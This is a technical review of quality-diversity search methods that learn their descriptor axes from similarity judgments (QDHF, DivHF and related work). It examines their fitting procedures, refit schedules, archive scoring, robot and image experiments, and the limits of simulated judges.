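The problem is worst with two axes. Directions in a plane form a circle, so cosine training fits only the angle, even though the archive has two dimensions. Three of the four simulated robots have two feet, and their true descriptor is a pair of numbers that can vary independently. If the oracle compared those pairs by distance, the angle alone could not represent them properly. The angle would be enough if the oracle also used cosines, but it would then treat a robot whose feet each touch the ground 10% of the time as identical to one whose feet each touch it 90% of the time.

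### How many axes to fit

In the experiments with oracles, the researchers knew how many axes they needed. Wang and colleagues gave the learned descriptor the same number of dimensions as the oracle's, and QDHF fitted two axes to judgments based on two coordinates. For castles, nobody knows the right number, and two may not be enough. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) points out that an arbitrary measure of dissimilarity cannot always be represented perfectly in a given number of dimensions.

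For example, suppose a plain stone castle, A, resembles each of six unusual castles more than any of those six resemble one another. A map with two axes can't show this. If castles B and C are both closer to A than to each other, then BC is the longest side of triangle ABC, so the angle at A is more than 60 degrees. Six such angles around A would add up to more than 360 degrees, so at most five castles can surround A in this way. With a third axis, there is room for 12.

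When Wang and colleagues doubled the number of dimensions, DivHF's predictions became more accurate. They attribute this to the model's greater capacity, though some of the gain may come from no longer being limited to a circle. They also warn that too many dimensions may be hard for people to understand and for QD algorithms to optimize.

With 20 intervals per axis, as in QDHF's image archive, two axes make 400 cells, three make 8,000 and four make 160,000. The image search generated at most 2,000 images per prompt, so at least three-quarters of a three-axis archive would have stayed empty. One way to choose the number of axes is to set some answers aside, fit two, three and four axes to the rest, and stop adding axes when predictions of the set-aside answers no longer improve. But the number of axes that predicts best may create more cells than the search can fill.

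### Weights that the answers don't reach

In the maze, QDHF had far fewer answers than weights, assuming that Ding and colleagues used both coordinates at every step.

When the projection is linear, an answer affects training through two lists of differences: the features of x1 minus those of x2, and the features of x1 minus those of x3. Ordinary gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting weights to lower a loss, changes each axis only by adding multiples of these lists. In the maze, 200 answers supply at most 400 lists, while each axis has 500 weights. Training therefore leaves an axis's arbitrary starting weights unchanged in at least 100 independent directions.

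This matters little while new solutions differ in the same ways as those in the questions, as they probably did in the maze. The leftover weights matter more when the search finds something new. If nearly all the castles in the questions are shown from ground level, the answers barely affect how the axes respond to differences between aerial views, so two aerial views could end up in distant cells for no reason that a person would recognize.

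Adding a penalty on large weights would shrink any weights the judgments don't determine toward zero, so the axes would ignore differences that no judge has seen. But the archive might then discard solutions that differ in a new way, because they would share a cell with familiar ones.

### Does a narrow descriptor keep only what matters?

Ding and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for using few axes, based on the information bottleneck principle. According to this principle, the best summary Z of some data X minimizes

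I(X; Z) − β·I(Z; Y),

where Y is what we want to predict and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The constant β sets how much prediction counts relative to compression. In QDHF, X is a solution, Z is its descriptor and Y is the judge's answer. Ding and colleagues argue that going down to two dimensions, when DreamSim uses 512, limits I(X; Z) and forces the descriptor to keep only what it needs to predict the answers.

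Using two numbers does not by itself limit how much information they hold. A single number can store two others by alternating their digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. QDHF's projection can't do this because it is linear, and it discards most of the information in CLIP's embedding. The archive also sets a limit, since knowing which of its 400 cells a solution occupies gives at most log₂ 400, or about 8.6, bits, but the loss does not depend on the cells.

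Training also does not penalize irrelevant information, because the hinge loss has no term corresponding to I(X; Z). In the castle example, suppose the axis equals the degree of ruin plus 0.3 times the brightness of the sky. The three descriptors become 0.96, 1.04 and 0.19, and the hinge loss is still zero. Training therefore leaves the sky term in the axis, although the judge ignored the sky.

A descriptor with few dimensions may also lose properties that people care about. If people compare castles by five independent properties, two linear axes can't preserve them all. DivHF made better predictions when its descriptor had twice as many dimensions, which is consistent with such a loss.

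As evidence for the argument, Ding and colleagues cite the arm experiment, in which they varied the number of answers. The QD score rose with the projection's accuracy on answers they had set aside, and they treat this accuracy as a measure of I(Z; Y). Users can therefore take poor predictions as a sign that the axes need more answers. But the experiment didn't vary the number of axes, so it can't show that a narrow descriptor works better than a wide one. The accuracy also applies only to solutions like those in the questions, and the search keeps producing new ones.

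## Running the search while the axes change

MAP-Elites uses learned axes just as it would use hand-written ones. DivHF fits its axes once, before the search starts, while QDHF fits them four times and collects judgments of new solutions during the search.

### The QDHF procedure

The algorithm of Ding and colleagues has eight steps:

1. Generate random solutions and compute their features.
2. Draw triplets from these solutions and collect the judge's answers.
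3. Fit the axes to the answers.
4. Compute the descriptor of every current solution and place the solutions in an empty archive, keeping the best one in each cell.
5. Run MAP-Elites until the next scheduled fit.
6. Draw new triplets from the archive and collect the judge's answers.
7. Refit the axes to the old and new answers together, starting from the current weights.
8. Go back to step 4. After the last refit, let MAP-Elites run to the end without further questions.

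The fits take place at iteration 1 and at 10%, 25% and 50% of the run, where an iteration is one batch of offspring. Each fit adds a quarter of the total judgments.

| Task | Iterations in the run | Fits at iteration | New judgments per fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic arm | 1,000 | 1, 100, 250, 500 | 250 |
| Maze | 1,000 | 1, 100, 250, 500 | 50 |
| Images | 200 | 1, 20, 50, 100 | 2,500 |

The old answers stay in the training set, so half of the answers used to learn the final axes are about solutions from the first tenth of the run.

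Ding and colleagues also built QDHF-Base, a baseline without refitting. It collects all its similarity judgments at the start, on random solutions, and never changes the axes afterward. They compare this order to that of RLHF.

DivHF follows the same order, collecting all 25,000 triplets before MAP-Elites begins. Wang and colleagues compare it with QDHF, but their version of QDHF is DivHF with a hinge loss instead of cross-entropy. That version also fits the axes only once, so the comparison does not test refitting.

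### Why refit, and what it costs

Random solutions are often poor, and they may differ from one another in other ways than good solutions do. For example, most random controllers for a walking robot make it fall over. A judge comparing three falls may go by whether the robot fell forward or backward, and an axis based on those answers would do little to separate robots that stay upright. Ding and colleagues therefore expect the first axes to describe later solutions badly, and QDHF did outperform QDHF-Base on the robotic arm.

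Even if the total number of judgments stays the same, refitting means learning the first axes from fewer of them. For the arm, QDHF fits its first axes to 250 judgments, while QDHF-Base can use all 1,000 from the start. The benefit is that QDHF's later judgments are more relevant.

If people supply the answers, the search also has to wait for them. The image search would pause three times after its first fit, each time for 2,500 answers. The computation is small by comparison, because a program can store each solution's features and apply the new weights to them without simulating the robot or generating the image again.

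### What a refit does to the archive

Suppose an archive of castles holds four elites in separate cells, with qualities 5, 7, 6 and 9, for a QD score of 27. The elites of quality 5 and 9 show the same ruin, one under a red sky and the other under a gray one, and the first axes separated them by sky color. New answers then show that the judge ignores the sky. After the refit, the two ruins share a cell and the archive keeps only the one of quality 9, leaving three elites and a QD score of 7 + 6 + 9 = 22.

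The score fell by 5 even though no castle became worse and the new axes are closer to the judge's view. Scores from before and after a refit are therefore not comparable. If the search later scores 26, we can't conclude that it is doing worse than when it scored 27.

If the search places only its current elites again after a refit, the QD score cannot rise at that moment. The new archive holds some or all of the old elites, and no quality is negative, so the sum of their qualities is at most what it was before. A plot of the score would drop or stay flat at each refit, then rise again. To measure progress over the whole run, a researcher has to save the archives and score them all on one set of axes, such as the final ones.

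A refit can also separate two solutions after the search has discarded one of them. Suppose the first axes ignored viewpoint, and an aerial view of a palace lost its cell to a slightly better view from the ground. If the new axes separate the two viewpoints, the aerial view would belong in its own cell, but the search no longer has it. Storing every solution would prevent such losses, because the program could refill the archive from all of them after each refit. For the arm, this means storing 100,000 lists of ten joint angles, or only a million numbers.

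### Solutions that nobody judges

The judge sees only solutions that the search has already found. Ding and colleagues present this as a strength, because the search keeps finding unfamiliar solutions for the judge to compare. But the current axes also influence which solutions the archive keeps for judging. In the palace example, the judge cannot compare the two viewpoints if the archive has kept only one of them.

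This makes wrongly separating two castles easier to correct than wrongly grouping them. If the axes separate two castles that people find alike, both stay in the archive, and a question about them can reveal the mistake. If the axes put two castles that people find different in the same cell, only one stays, so the judge can't compare them. The judge may still see a comparable pair from neighboring cells. Drawing some triplets from discarded solutions would help.

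The schedule also freezes the axes for the second half of the run, which produces 50,000 of the 100,000 solutions in the arm experiment. If the search finds a new way to fill cells at iteration 600, no judge sees the results, so the search can exploit any errors in the axes for the rest of the run. Ding and colleagues refit less and less often because, they argue, the learned axes become more robust. A refit near the end would also merge some cells and leave little time to fill the ones it opened, which is a practical reason to stop early. Saving some judgments for a refit at 75% of the run would be a compromise, though it would leave fewer for the earlier fits.

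### Setting the bounds of a learned space

A grid needs a lowest and highest value for each axis. For the fraction of time that a foot touches the ground, these are 0 and 1. A learned axis has an arbitrary scale, so someone has to choose its bounds after each fit.

Grid bounds set to the range of the current solutions can be much too narrow early in the run. If we draw all the joint angles of a ten-segment arm at random, the segments point in unrelated directions and partly cancel out, so most of these arms end fairly close to the base. A square that just encloses the end points of 100 random arms would typically cover only about 40% of the area that the arm can reach. Later solutions would land outside the grid, and the program would have to reject them or put them in the outermost cells. Bounds that are too wide waste cells. If both axes of a two-axis grid are twice as long as necessary,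 three-quarters of the grid stays empty.

Another option is an archive without fixed cells, which accepts a solution if it lies far enough from those already stored. This archive needs no bounds, but someone still has to choose the minimum distance, and the right value changes whenever a refit stretches or shrinks the space. The similarity judgments don't determine this distance, just as they don't determine the size of a cell.

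The user fixes the number of cells in a CVT archive in advance, so adding axes doesn't increase it. However, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) point out in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* that adding axes makes the cells very large. Having 10,000 cells is equivalent to dividing each axis into 100 intervals in a two-axis space, but only about 2.5 in a ten-axis space. A small mutation will rarely move a solution out of a cell that large, so the search has trouble reaching new cells.

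### Discount Model Search

A large cell also hides which solutions inside it are heading somewhere new. Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, tackle this problem in a method called CMA-MAE. Instead of mutating elites at random, CMA-MAE draws solutions from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by how much they improve the archive, and shifts the distribution toward the highest-ranked ones. The improvement is

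Δ(x) = f(x) − t,

where f(x) is the solution's quality and t is a discount value stored for its cell. When a solution's quality exceeds t, the discount value rises to (1 − α)t + αf(x). With α = 0.1, a solution of quality 90 raises t from 0 to only 9. Another solution of quality 100 would still earn an improvement of 91, so the search keeps working on the cell for a while before moving on.

If two equally good solutions fall into the same cell, they get the same improvement, even if one is next to unexplored cells. CMA-MAE then has no information about which direction to search. In one test with ten axes and 10,000 cells, it drew 540 solutions per iteration, but they eventually landed in only about 30 different cells.

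Discount Model Search (DMS) replaces the stored values with a neural network that computes a discount value from the descriptor. The network's output varies smoothly, so two solutions in one cell can receive different values. The archive still uses cells to store elites. Tjanaka and colleagues also train the network to output the lowest possible discount value at the centers of some empty cells. Without this step, the network gave arbitrary values in unexplored regions, and performance dropped.

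They tested DMS on a benchmark that projects most solutions into the middle of the descriptor space, which makes the outer cells hard to reach. Average coverage over 20 runs, with a simple bowl-shaped quality function, was as follows:

| Number of axes | DMS | CMA-MAE | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 89% | 7% | 2% |
| 20 | 96% | 9% | 36% |
| 50 | 87% | 24% | 41% |

Learned axes may create the same difficulty. When an axis adds up hundreds of features, most solutions can fall near its middle because independent variations partly cancel, as they do in the random arms. But the benchmark is designed to exaggerate the problem. On a simulated arm with 100 joints and two axes, DMS covered 80% of the cells and CMA-MAE covered 79%.

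Training the network takes time. With ten axes, DMS ran for 876 seconds on the benchmark, compared with 334 for CMA-MAE and 190 for MAP-Elites. The difference between DMS and CMA-MAE almost disappeared in an image task, where generating and scoring the pictures took most of the time.

That image task also shows a way to request diversity without naming axes or answering similarity questions. The researchers supplied 10,000 landscape photographs, each the center of a cell, and searched for faces of hikers who would suit each landscape. DMS found hikers for 377 of them, including people in thick jackets for the mountains. Two versions of MAP-Elites filled more cells on average, but by using inputs far outside the image generator's training range, which incurred large penalties.

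Someone who wants varied castles could likewise supply examples, but the program would still need a way to measure which castle matches which example. In the hiker task, CLIP provided that measure.

Tjanaka and colleagues kept the descriptor function fixed throughout each run. In a search that refits its axes, the same descriptor would refer to different solutions after each refit, so the discount network would need retraining as well.

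### Soft Quality-Diversity

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, who also developed AutoQD, remove the cells from the objective altogether. They compare each solution to a lamp whose brightness is its quality and whose light fades with distance. At any point b in descriptor space, the value of a collection is that of the brightest light reaching it:

v(b) = max over solutions n of f_n · exp(−‖b − b_n‖² / 2σ²),

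where f_n and b_n are the quality and descriptor of solution n, and σ sets how far the light reaches. The Soft QD Score is the integral of v(b) over the whole space. As σ shrinks toward zero, it approaches the ordinary QD score on a very fine archive, apart from a constant factor.

The integral is hard to maximize directly, so their algorithm, SQUAD, maximizes a simpler expression that never exceeds it, again apart from a constant factor:

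Σ f_n − Σ over pairs i < j of √(f_i f_j) · exp(−‖b_i − b_j‖² / γ²).

The first sum rewards quality, and the second penalizes solutions for being close together. Here γ² = 8σ², so γ controls the range of the penalty. The algorithm starts with a fixed number of random solutions and adjusts them by gradient ascent. To save time, it counts only the penalties between each solution and its nearest neighbors.

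In the four-castle example, suppose only the elites of quality 5 and 9 are close enough for the penalty to matter. If the distance between them is γ, the penalty is √45 × e⁻¹, or about 2.5, and the total is 24.5. As that distance shrinks to zero, the total falls smoothly to 20.3. With cells, the score drops from 27 to 22 as soon as the two elites share a cell. The limit of 20.3 is below 22 because the simpler expression underestimates the value of overlapping solutions.

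In tests with 4, 8 and 16 axes, two gradient-based methods with 10,000-cell archives did slightly better than SQUAD at 4 axes. SQUAD had the highest average QD score at 16, although its lead over one of them was not statistically significant. SQUAD's lead was larger when the algorithms searched for portraits of "a detective from a noir film" that varied along seven axes, such as pose and hair color. It averaged a QD score of about 2,550 over five runs, compared with 390 for the next best method. In another image task, raising γ² made the solutions more diverse but lower in quality, so a user can adjust the balance with one setting. With learned axes, the user would have to choose γ again after any refit that changed the scale.

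SQUAD could make refitting less disruptive. When new axes bring two solutions together, the algorithm keeps both, and the penalty pushes them apart over the following steps. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis did not test it with changing axes, though.

It also requires knowing how a small change in a solution affects both its quality and its descriptor. For the robotic arm, simple formulas give these effects. For images, the program would have to trace them back through the image generator, which Ding and colleagues treated as a black box. For a robot that bumps into the walls of a maze, there may be no usable gradients.

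## Tests where the right axes are known

The correct axes for castles are unknown, so researchers cannot directly measure how close learned axes come to them. Both groups therefore tested their methods on simulated robots, for which they chose the correct axes, or true descriptor, themselves. An oracle used the true descriptor to answer every similarity question, but the fitting step had no access to it. Afterward, a program sorted the solutions by the true descriptor, so that searches with different learned axes were scored on the same grid.

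### Two ways to score a run

Ding and colleagues calculate the QD score on the true grid, scaled to run from 0 to 100, for two sets of solutions. The first is everything the search generated, including what it later discarded, and its score shows how widely the search explored. The second is the final archive, and they use its score to measure how well the learned axes agree with the true ones.

A search that uses the true axes gets almost the same score both ways, because it keeps the best solution it finds in every true cell. A search that uses learned axes may discard a solution that the true grid would have kept. Users who learn axes because nobody can write them down have no true descriptor for recovering those solutions, so the archive score is closer to what they would get.

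The archive score can fall even when the learned axes reproduce every distance exactly, because the cell boundaries can differ. Suppose the true axis runs from 0 to 4, with four cells of width 1. The learned axis is the same, except that its cell boundaries lie at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The search finds solutions at 0.4, 0.6, 1.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 3.2, which cover all four true cells. On the learned axis, 0.6 and 1.2 share a cell, as do 2.6 and 3.2. The archive keeps only the better solution in each cell, which here is the first of each pair. It therefore ends with 0.4, 0.6, 2.4 and 2.6, which cover only two of the true cells. Coverage is 100% over all solutions found but 50% in the final archive.

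Suppose the learned and true grids both have two axes and cells of the same size, and each learned cell holds one elite at a random position. If the grids are offset by a random amount along each axis, the elites fill about 75% of the true cells on average. A final archive can therefore lose a quarter of its coverage just because the cell boundaries don't line up.

### The robotic arm

The arm has ten joints, and its quality is higher when the joint angles vary less, so an arm that bends evenly scores higher than one with a sharp kink. The true descriptor is the position of the arm's end, on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Ding and colleagues ran each method 20 times. They compared QDHF with QDHF-Base, which never refits its axes, and with AURORA, which learns its axes without any judgments. They ran AURORA with principal component analysis and with an autoencoder, each either fitted once before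 the search or retrained during it.

The table gives average QD scores for the arm and for the maze, which the researchers ran 10 times. The AURORA rows show the score of whichever of its two encoders did better in each column.

| Method | Arm, all solutions | Arm, final archive | Maze, all solutions | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA, fitted once | 38.5 | 14.3 | 35.9 | 22.9 |
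| AURORA, retrained | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 19.4 |
| QDHF-Base | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| True axes | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Over all solutions on the arm, QDHF came within 2.3 points of the search that used the true axes. An arm that can turn freely reaches every point in a disk, and a disk fills π/4, or about 79%, of the smallest square around it. The search with the true axes covered 79.5% of the cells and QDHF covered 77.3%, so there was probably little left for either to find.

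Both the judgments and the refitting helped. Among methods that fit their axes once, QDHF-Base scored 16 points higher than AURORA. Among methods that refit them, QDHF scored 19.5 points higher than the retrained AURORA. But QDHF-Base scored 54.5 and the retrained AURORA 53.0, so judgments about random arms helped the search explore only about as much as retraining did.

We can work out why AURORA does badly here. Its input is the same 20 cosines and sines that QDHF uses. If the joint angles are random over the full circle, each of these features has a variance of 1/2 and no two are correlated. The variance is then the same in every direction, so principal component analysis does not favor the two weighted sums that determine the oracle's answers.

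In the final archive, QDHF's score drops to 56.4 and its coverage drops from 77.3% to 59.9%. Ding and colleagues treat this drop as a measure of alignment, but the misalignment may be very small. Mismatched cell boundaries alone could remove a quarter of the coverage, which would reduce it to 58% and account for the entire loss. Coverage falls much further for the other methods, from 62.7% to 34.1% for QDHF-Base and from 63.2% to 18.9% for the retrained AURORA with an autoencoder. Mismatched boundaries can't explain drops that large, so those methods' axes must differ from the true ones in more important ways.

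### Fewer answers and wrong answers

In Ding and colleagues' tests on the arm, the QD score and the accuracy on set-aside answers both rose with the number of training answers. More answers improve the axes in every respect, so both measures were bound to rise. The result does not show that accuracy predicts the score when the model or the loss changes, and the DivHF results below suggest that it often doesn't.

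Another experiment on the arm flipped a random share of the oracle's answers to imitate human error. Flipping 5% of 1,000 answers makes 50 of them wrong.

| Answers flipped | QD score, all solutions | QD score, final archive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 ± 0.9 | 56.4 ± 0.9 |
| 5% | 72.4 ± 0.8 | 55.6 ± 0.7 |
| 10% | 68.3 ± 4.7 | 44.5 ± 11.5 |
| 20% | 62.6 ± 5.1 | 35.4 ± 10.1 |

A judge who guesses on 40% of the questions gets about 20% of all answers wrong. Even with that many wrong answers, QDHF's averages were higher than those of QDHF-Base with perfect answers, and Ding and colleagues conclude that QDHF is robust to noise.

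The conclusion holds better for exploration than for the archive. With 20% of the answers flipped, the score over all solutions falls by 14%, while the archive score falls by 37%. Rough axes can still help the search find new kinds of solutions, but they are a poor basis for choosing which ones to keep. With 10% flipped, the spread in archive scores across runs rises from about 1 point to 11.5, so some runs must have produced much worse archives than others. A user who runs the search once would not know whether they had one of the worse archives unless they had set aside some answers to check it.

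### The maze

In the maze task, a small neural network steers a wheeled robot that has laser sensors. Walls block the direct routes, so the robot may have to turn away from a place to reach it. The true descriptor is the robot's final position, again on a 50 by 50 grid.

In the maze, QDHF scored 42.0 over all solutions, close to the 42.7 scored by the search with the true axes. But the judgments helped much less than they did on the arm. The methods that fit their axes once all scored between 35.5 and 35.9, with or without judgments. Among the methods that refit their axes, QDHF scored 2 points higher than the best version of AURORA, but each method's scores varied by about that much between runs. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from updating the axes during the search.

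This makes sense if the robots start from the same spot. Their paths spread out over time, so their late positions vary the most, and principal component analysis will put most of its weight on those positions. The direction of greatest variance is then close to what the oracle uses to judge similarity. Plots of the archives support this explanation by showing that AURORA, like QDHF, learned a rotated map of the maze. Ding and colleagues report that QDHF matched the true scale more closely than AURORA, especially in areas the search had rarely visited.

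The final archives are much worse. QDHF scored 22.5, slightly below QDHF-Base at 23.7 and well below the search with the true axes at 42.7. QDHF filled more cells than QDHF-Base, 27.2% compared with 24.4%, but the average quality per filled cell (score divided by coverage) was lower, at 0.83 compared with 0.97. The search with the true axes averaged only 0.81, so hard-to-reach cells probably have lower quality in general.

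QDHF had found solutions for 51.3% of the true cells, but its archive lost nearly half of those cells. Mismatched boundaries would leave about 38% of the true cells filled. The learned axes may also distort distances, which would not be surprising with 200 answers used to fit far more weights. Rotation may contribute too. A turn of 45 degrees would put half of the learned cells outside the maze, leaving the archive room for solutions in at most 26% of the true cells, even if the learned axes reproduced every distance exactly.

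The 27.2% therefore shows that the archive would serve a user poorly, but not that QDHF failed to learn how the oracle judges similarity. Accuracy on set-aside answers would help settle whether it learned this, but Ding and colleagues report that accuracy only for the arm. They could also rotate the learned grid to line up with the true one before running the search, or score the archive with a measure that uses no cells, such as the Soft QD Score.

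### DivHF on four simulated robots

Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on four standard simulated robots: the two-footed HalfCheetah and Walker2D, the four-legged Ant, and a Humanoid. The true descriptor is the fraction of time each foot touches the ground. These tasks are harder than the arm and the maze because the network has to infer foot contact from a record of the robot's movement.

They first measured how often the learned descriptor ranks all three pairs in a triplet in the same order as the oracle. Guessing gets this right one time in six (0.17). They then used each descriptor in MAP-Elites, sorted the solutions by the true descriptor and calculated the QD score. They report a single score for each method and do not separate the solutions the search found from those its archive kept.

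The table compares DivHF with an autoencoder, which uses no judgments, and with a version of DivHF that uses QDHF's hinge loss. The last three columns give each method's QD score as a percentage of the score with the true axes.

| Robot | Accuracy, autoencoder | Accuracy, hinge loss | Accuracy, DivHF | Score, autoencoder | Score, hinge loss | Score, DivHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 29% | 31% | 33% |
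| Walker2D | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 30% | 53% | 50% |
| Ant | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 3% | 33% | 35% |
| Humanoid | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 40% | 29% | 48% |

DivHF had higher accuracy and a higher QD score than the autoencoder on all four robots, so the judgments clearly helped. On Ant, its QD score was more than ten times as high. But DivHF's QD scores were only a third to a half of those obtained with the true axes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is large and expect further improvement.

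They also observe that more accurate descriptors generally lead to higher QD scores. This holds for the averages over the four robots, but not for HalfCheetah. On that robot, a variant of DivHF with a simpler network and loss was less accurate than DivHF (0.347 compared with 0.563) but had a higher QD score. It scored about 1.37 million, or 54% of the score with the true axes, while DivHF scored about 0.85 million.

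Wang and colleagues tested six learned descriptors: DivHF, three variants of it, the hinge-loss version, and the autoencoder. In their published averages, the rank correlation between accuracy and QD score is 0.89 for Ant, 0.71 for Walker2D, 0.60 for Humanoid and 0.09 for HalfCheetah. A correlation of 1 means both measures rank the methods in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Six methods are too few for precise estimates, but accuracy was clearly a poor guide to QD score on HalfCheetah.

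Several things could explain this. The QD score combines variety with quality, so a search that finds faster gaits can score higher without finding more kinds of gait. Accuracy also depends on which triplets are in the test set, and the search may produce movements unlike any in those triplets. Finally, accuracy depends on the ranking of distances, but the archive also depends on their sizes, so a descriptor could rank every pair correctly and still put most gaits into a few cells.

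### DivHF against QDHF's loss

Wang and colleagues conclude that DivHF performs better than QDHF. In the table, DivHF was more accurate on all four robots, though only by 0.002 on Humanoid. It also had a higher QD score on every robot except Walker2D, where QDHF's hinge loss scored higher.

On average, the hinge loss reached 88% of DivHF's QD score. Most of the shortfall comes from Humanoid, where it reached only 61%, compared with an average of about 98% on the other three robots. DivHF's lead on Humanoid is hard to attribute to better learning of the oracle's answers, because the two methods had nearly the same accuracy there. The autoencoder also had a higher QD score than the hinge loss on that robot, despite lower accuracy.

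These results are therefore only weak evidence that the cross-entropy loss improves the search. They are also of little use for judging QDHF as a whole, because the hinge-loss version never refitted its axes. On the arm, refitting raised QDHF's score over all solutions by 18 points, far more than the two losses usually differed here.

### What a simulated judge leaves out

Ding and colleagues say they used an oracle instead of people because comparing methods consistently requires a known measure of diversity. That is a good reason, and the results show that fitting and searching can work together. But people judge similarity differently from an oracle and make different mistakes.

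Random flips are unrealistic mistakes because they are as likely on an obvious comparison as on a close one. *S-EPOA* (2024), a paper on teaching robots from preferences, uses a simulated judge that errs only when the two options are nearly equal, which is meant to imitate human uncertainty better than random flips do.

A judge will often have to compare two nearly equal distances. If the judge compares two arms with a reference arm, and their end points lie at random in a disk around the reference arm's end point, the shorter distance is at least 90% of the longer one in 19% of questions. A judge who guesses on those questions and gets the rest right will be wrong about 10% of the time, which is the middle level in the flipping experiment. But each of these mistakes only swaps two nearly equal distances, so it should distort the axes less than a random flip. The test with 10% flipped answers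 may therefore overstate the harm from such mistakes.

People are not always this consistent, though. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave real-time feedback on agents in three games, including bowling and hide-and-seek. Moments that looked almost identical received very different feedback, and for most evaluators the researchers found no clear match between the agent's behavior and the person's feedback. Comparing three solutions side by side is probably easier than rating a game as it unfolds, so error rates may well be lower for similarity questions. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that people err on only 5% of answers.

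People comparing movements also have to remember them. In *Improving through Interaction* (2026), 14 people ranked robot movements, three at a time to limit the mental effort. Participants in a pilot study needed a way to refer back to movements they had already seen, so the researchers added a box to the screen for this. A DivHF question also involves three movements, but the oracle answers it from stored numbers.

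The more serious limitation is that a person may judge similarity by something other than the true descriptor. An arm can reach the same point by bending to the left or to the right. The oracle treats the two poses as identical because it compares only the end points, but someone looking at drawings of the arms could reasonably call them very different. Axes fitted to that person's answers would separate the poses, leaving fewer cells in the archive for different end points. The archive's score on the true grid would fall, even though the axes matched the person's judgments. Collecting more answers would not raise the score, because these disagreements are consistent and so do not cancel out as random mistakes do.

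The arm and maze tests also made fitting easier than usual, because a linear projection could recover the true axes exactly. The DivHF tests are closer to the general problem in this respect, and their scores were much lower.

### Later work

We know of no independent replication or later application of QDHF or DivHF. The closest is Wang and colleagues' test of QDHF's loss. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's evaluation of AutoQD included two methods that train groups of diverse controllers, DvD-ES and SMERL, but none that uses similarity judgments. We therefore don't know how methods that use these judgments would compare with the best recent methods that don't, even on simulated robots, where an oracle would make the comparison easy.

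Other researchers have kept looking for ways to avoid writing axes by hand. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) learns them without human input and criticizes AURORA for lacking a structured archive like that of MAP-Elites. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) has a language model define the descriptor, given a task and a list of quantities that a simulator can measure.

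In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) give people a larger role. They argue that preference feedback requires too many answers and works poorly with a mixture of skills such as running, jumping and walking. They instead ask people to label the behaviors they recognize, and then reward a robot for learning skills that differ in meaning. A label such as "jumping" is easy to interpret and may convey more than a single comparison, but people need a word for each kind of behavior, which they don't need to answer similarity questions.

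## Image generation with a trained judge during the search and people at the end

Nobody can write an oracle for pictures of castles because the true descriptor is unknown. In their image experiment, Ding and colleagues used DreamSim as a stand-in judge during the search and asked people to compare the results afterward.

### How people labeled the training images

Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) describe the model and the human judgments behind it in *DreamSim*. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates images from text, to make 100,000 triplets of images. The images in each triplet came from the same prompt, "An image of a" followed by a category, such as a type of flower, food or scene, so they shared a subject but differed in pose, viewpoint, color or the number of objects.

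Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, answered questions in QDHF's format, choosing which of two images was more similar to a reference. Each worker answered 50 real questions and 10 trick questions, in which one option was the reference image and the other came from an unrelated prompt. Fu and colleagues discarded all answers from the roughly 20% of participants who failed at least one trick question.

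The labeling took ten rounds, and a triplet stayed in only as long as all of its valid votes agreed. The 20,019 triplets that remained had at least six matching votes each and an average of seven. Fu and colleagues call this dataset NIGHTS. It cost them about $4,780 in worker payments.

A worker took about 3 minutes for the whole assignment, including two practice questions, or roughly 3 seconds per question. That is a better guide to how long image questions take than the 27 seconds people took to choose among robot signals. At this pace, one person could give the 10,000 answers in QDHF's image budget in about eight hours, for $100 at 1 cent per answer. But Ding and colleagues ran the search on 200 prompts, which would cost $20,000 if each needed its own 10,000 answers.

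Fu and colleagues removed four out of five triplets because they wanted judgments that are instinctive and the same for everyone. The second round alone removed 18,904 triplets, which suggests that any two people disagree on about a fifth of such questions. The dropped triplets probably include many like the photographed ruin, the photographed palace and the drawn ruin, where the answer depends on whether a person judges by the building or the medium. Such triplets still come up during a search, and DreamSim always ranks the same triplet the same way. The axes therefore reflect a single way of judging similarity, and nothing in the training data indicates that other people would disagree.

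### How well DreamSim predicts people's answers

DreamSim builds on existing vision networks, which convert an image into a list of numbers. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. Fu and colleagues adjusted less than 1% of the networks' weights to fit the NIGHTS answers, using a hinge loss like QDHF's. They then tested how often various measures picked the same image as people did on 2,120 triplets kept out of training.

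| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Comparing pixels (PSNR) | 57.1% |
| CLIP | 82.2% |
| DINO | 90.1% |
| DINO, adjusted to fit NIGHTS | 94.6% |
| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined, adjusted to fit NIGHTS | 96.2% |

DINO is a vision network trained on images without labels, and OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP. The combination in the last row is the full DreamSim model, but Ding and colleagues used the DINO-only version in the row above it.

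These percentages are for triplets on which everyone agreed, and no judge could do as well on the original 100,000. If two people agree 80% of the time, a judge that always gave the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen person 80% to 89% of the time.

QDHF takes its 512 image features from a network the same size as the one in the CLIP row. Fitting a projection to DreamSim's answers could raise the agreement above 82.2%, but reducing the 512 features to two numbers could lower it. When Fu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to DreamSim's own features, 512 components preserved nearly all of the agreement (95.7%), while a single component reduced it to 63.4%. Two axes fitted to similarity judgments should do better than one axis chosen for its variance, but we don't know how much better because Ding and colleagues do not report how accurately their image axes predict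 DreamSim's answers.

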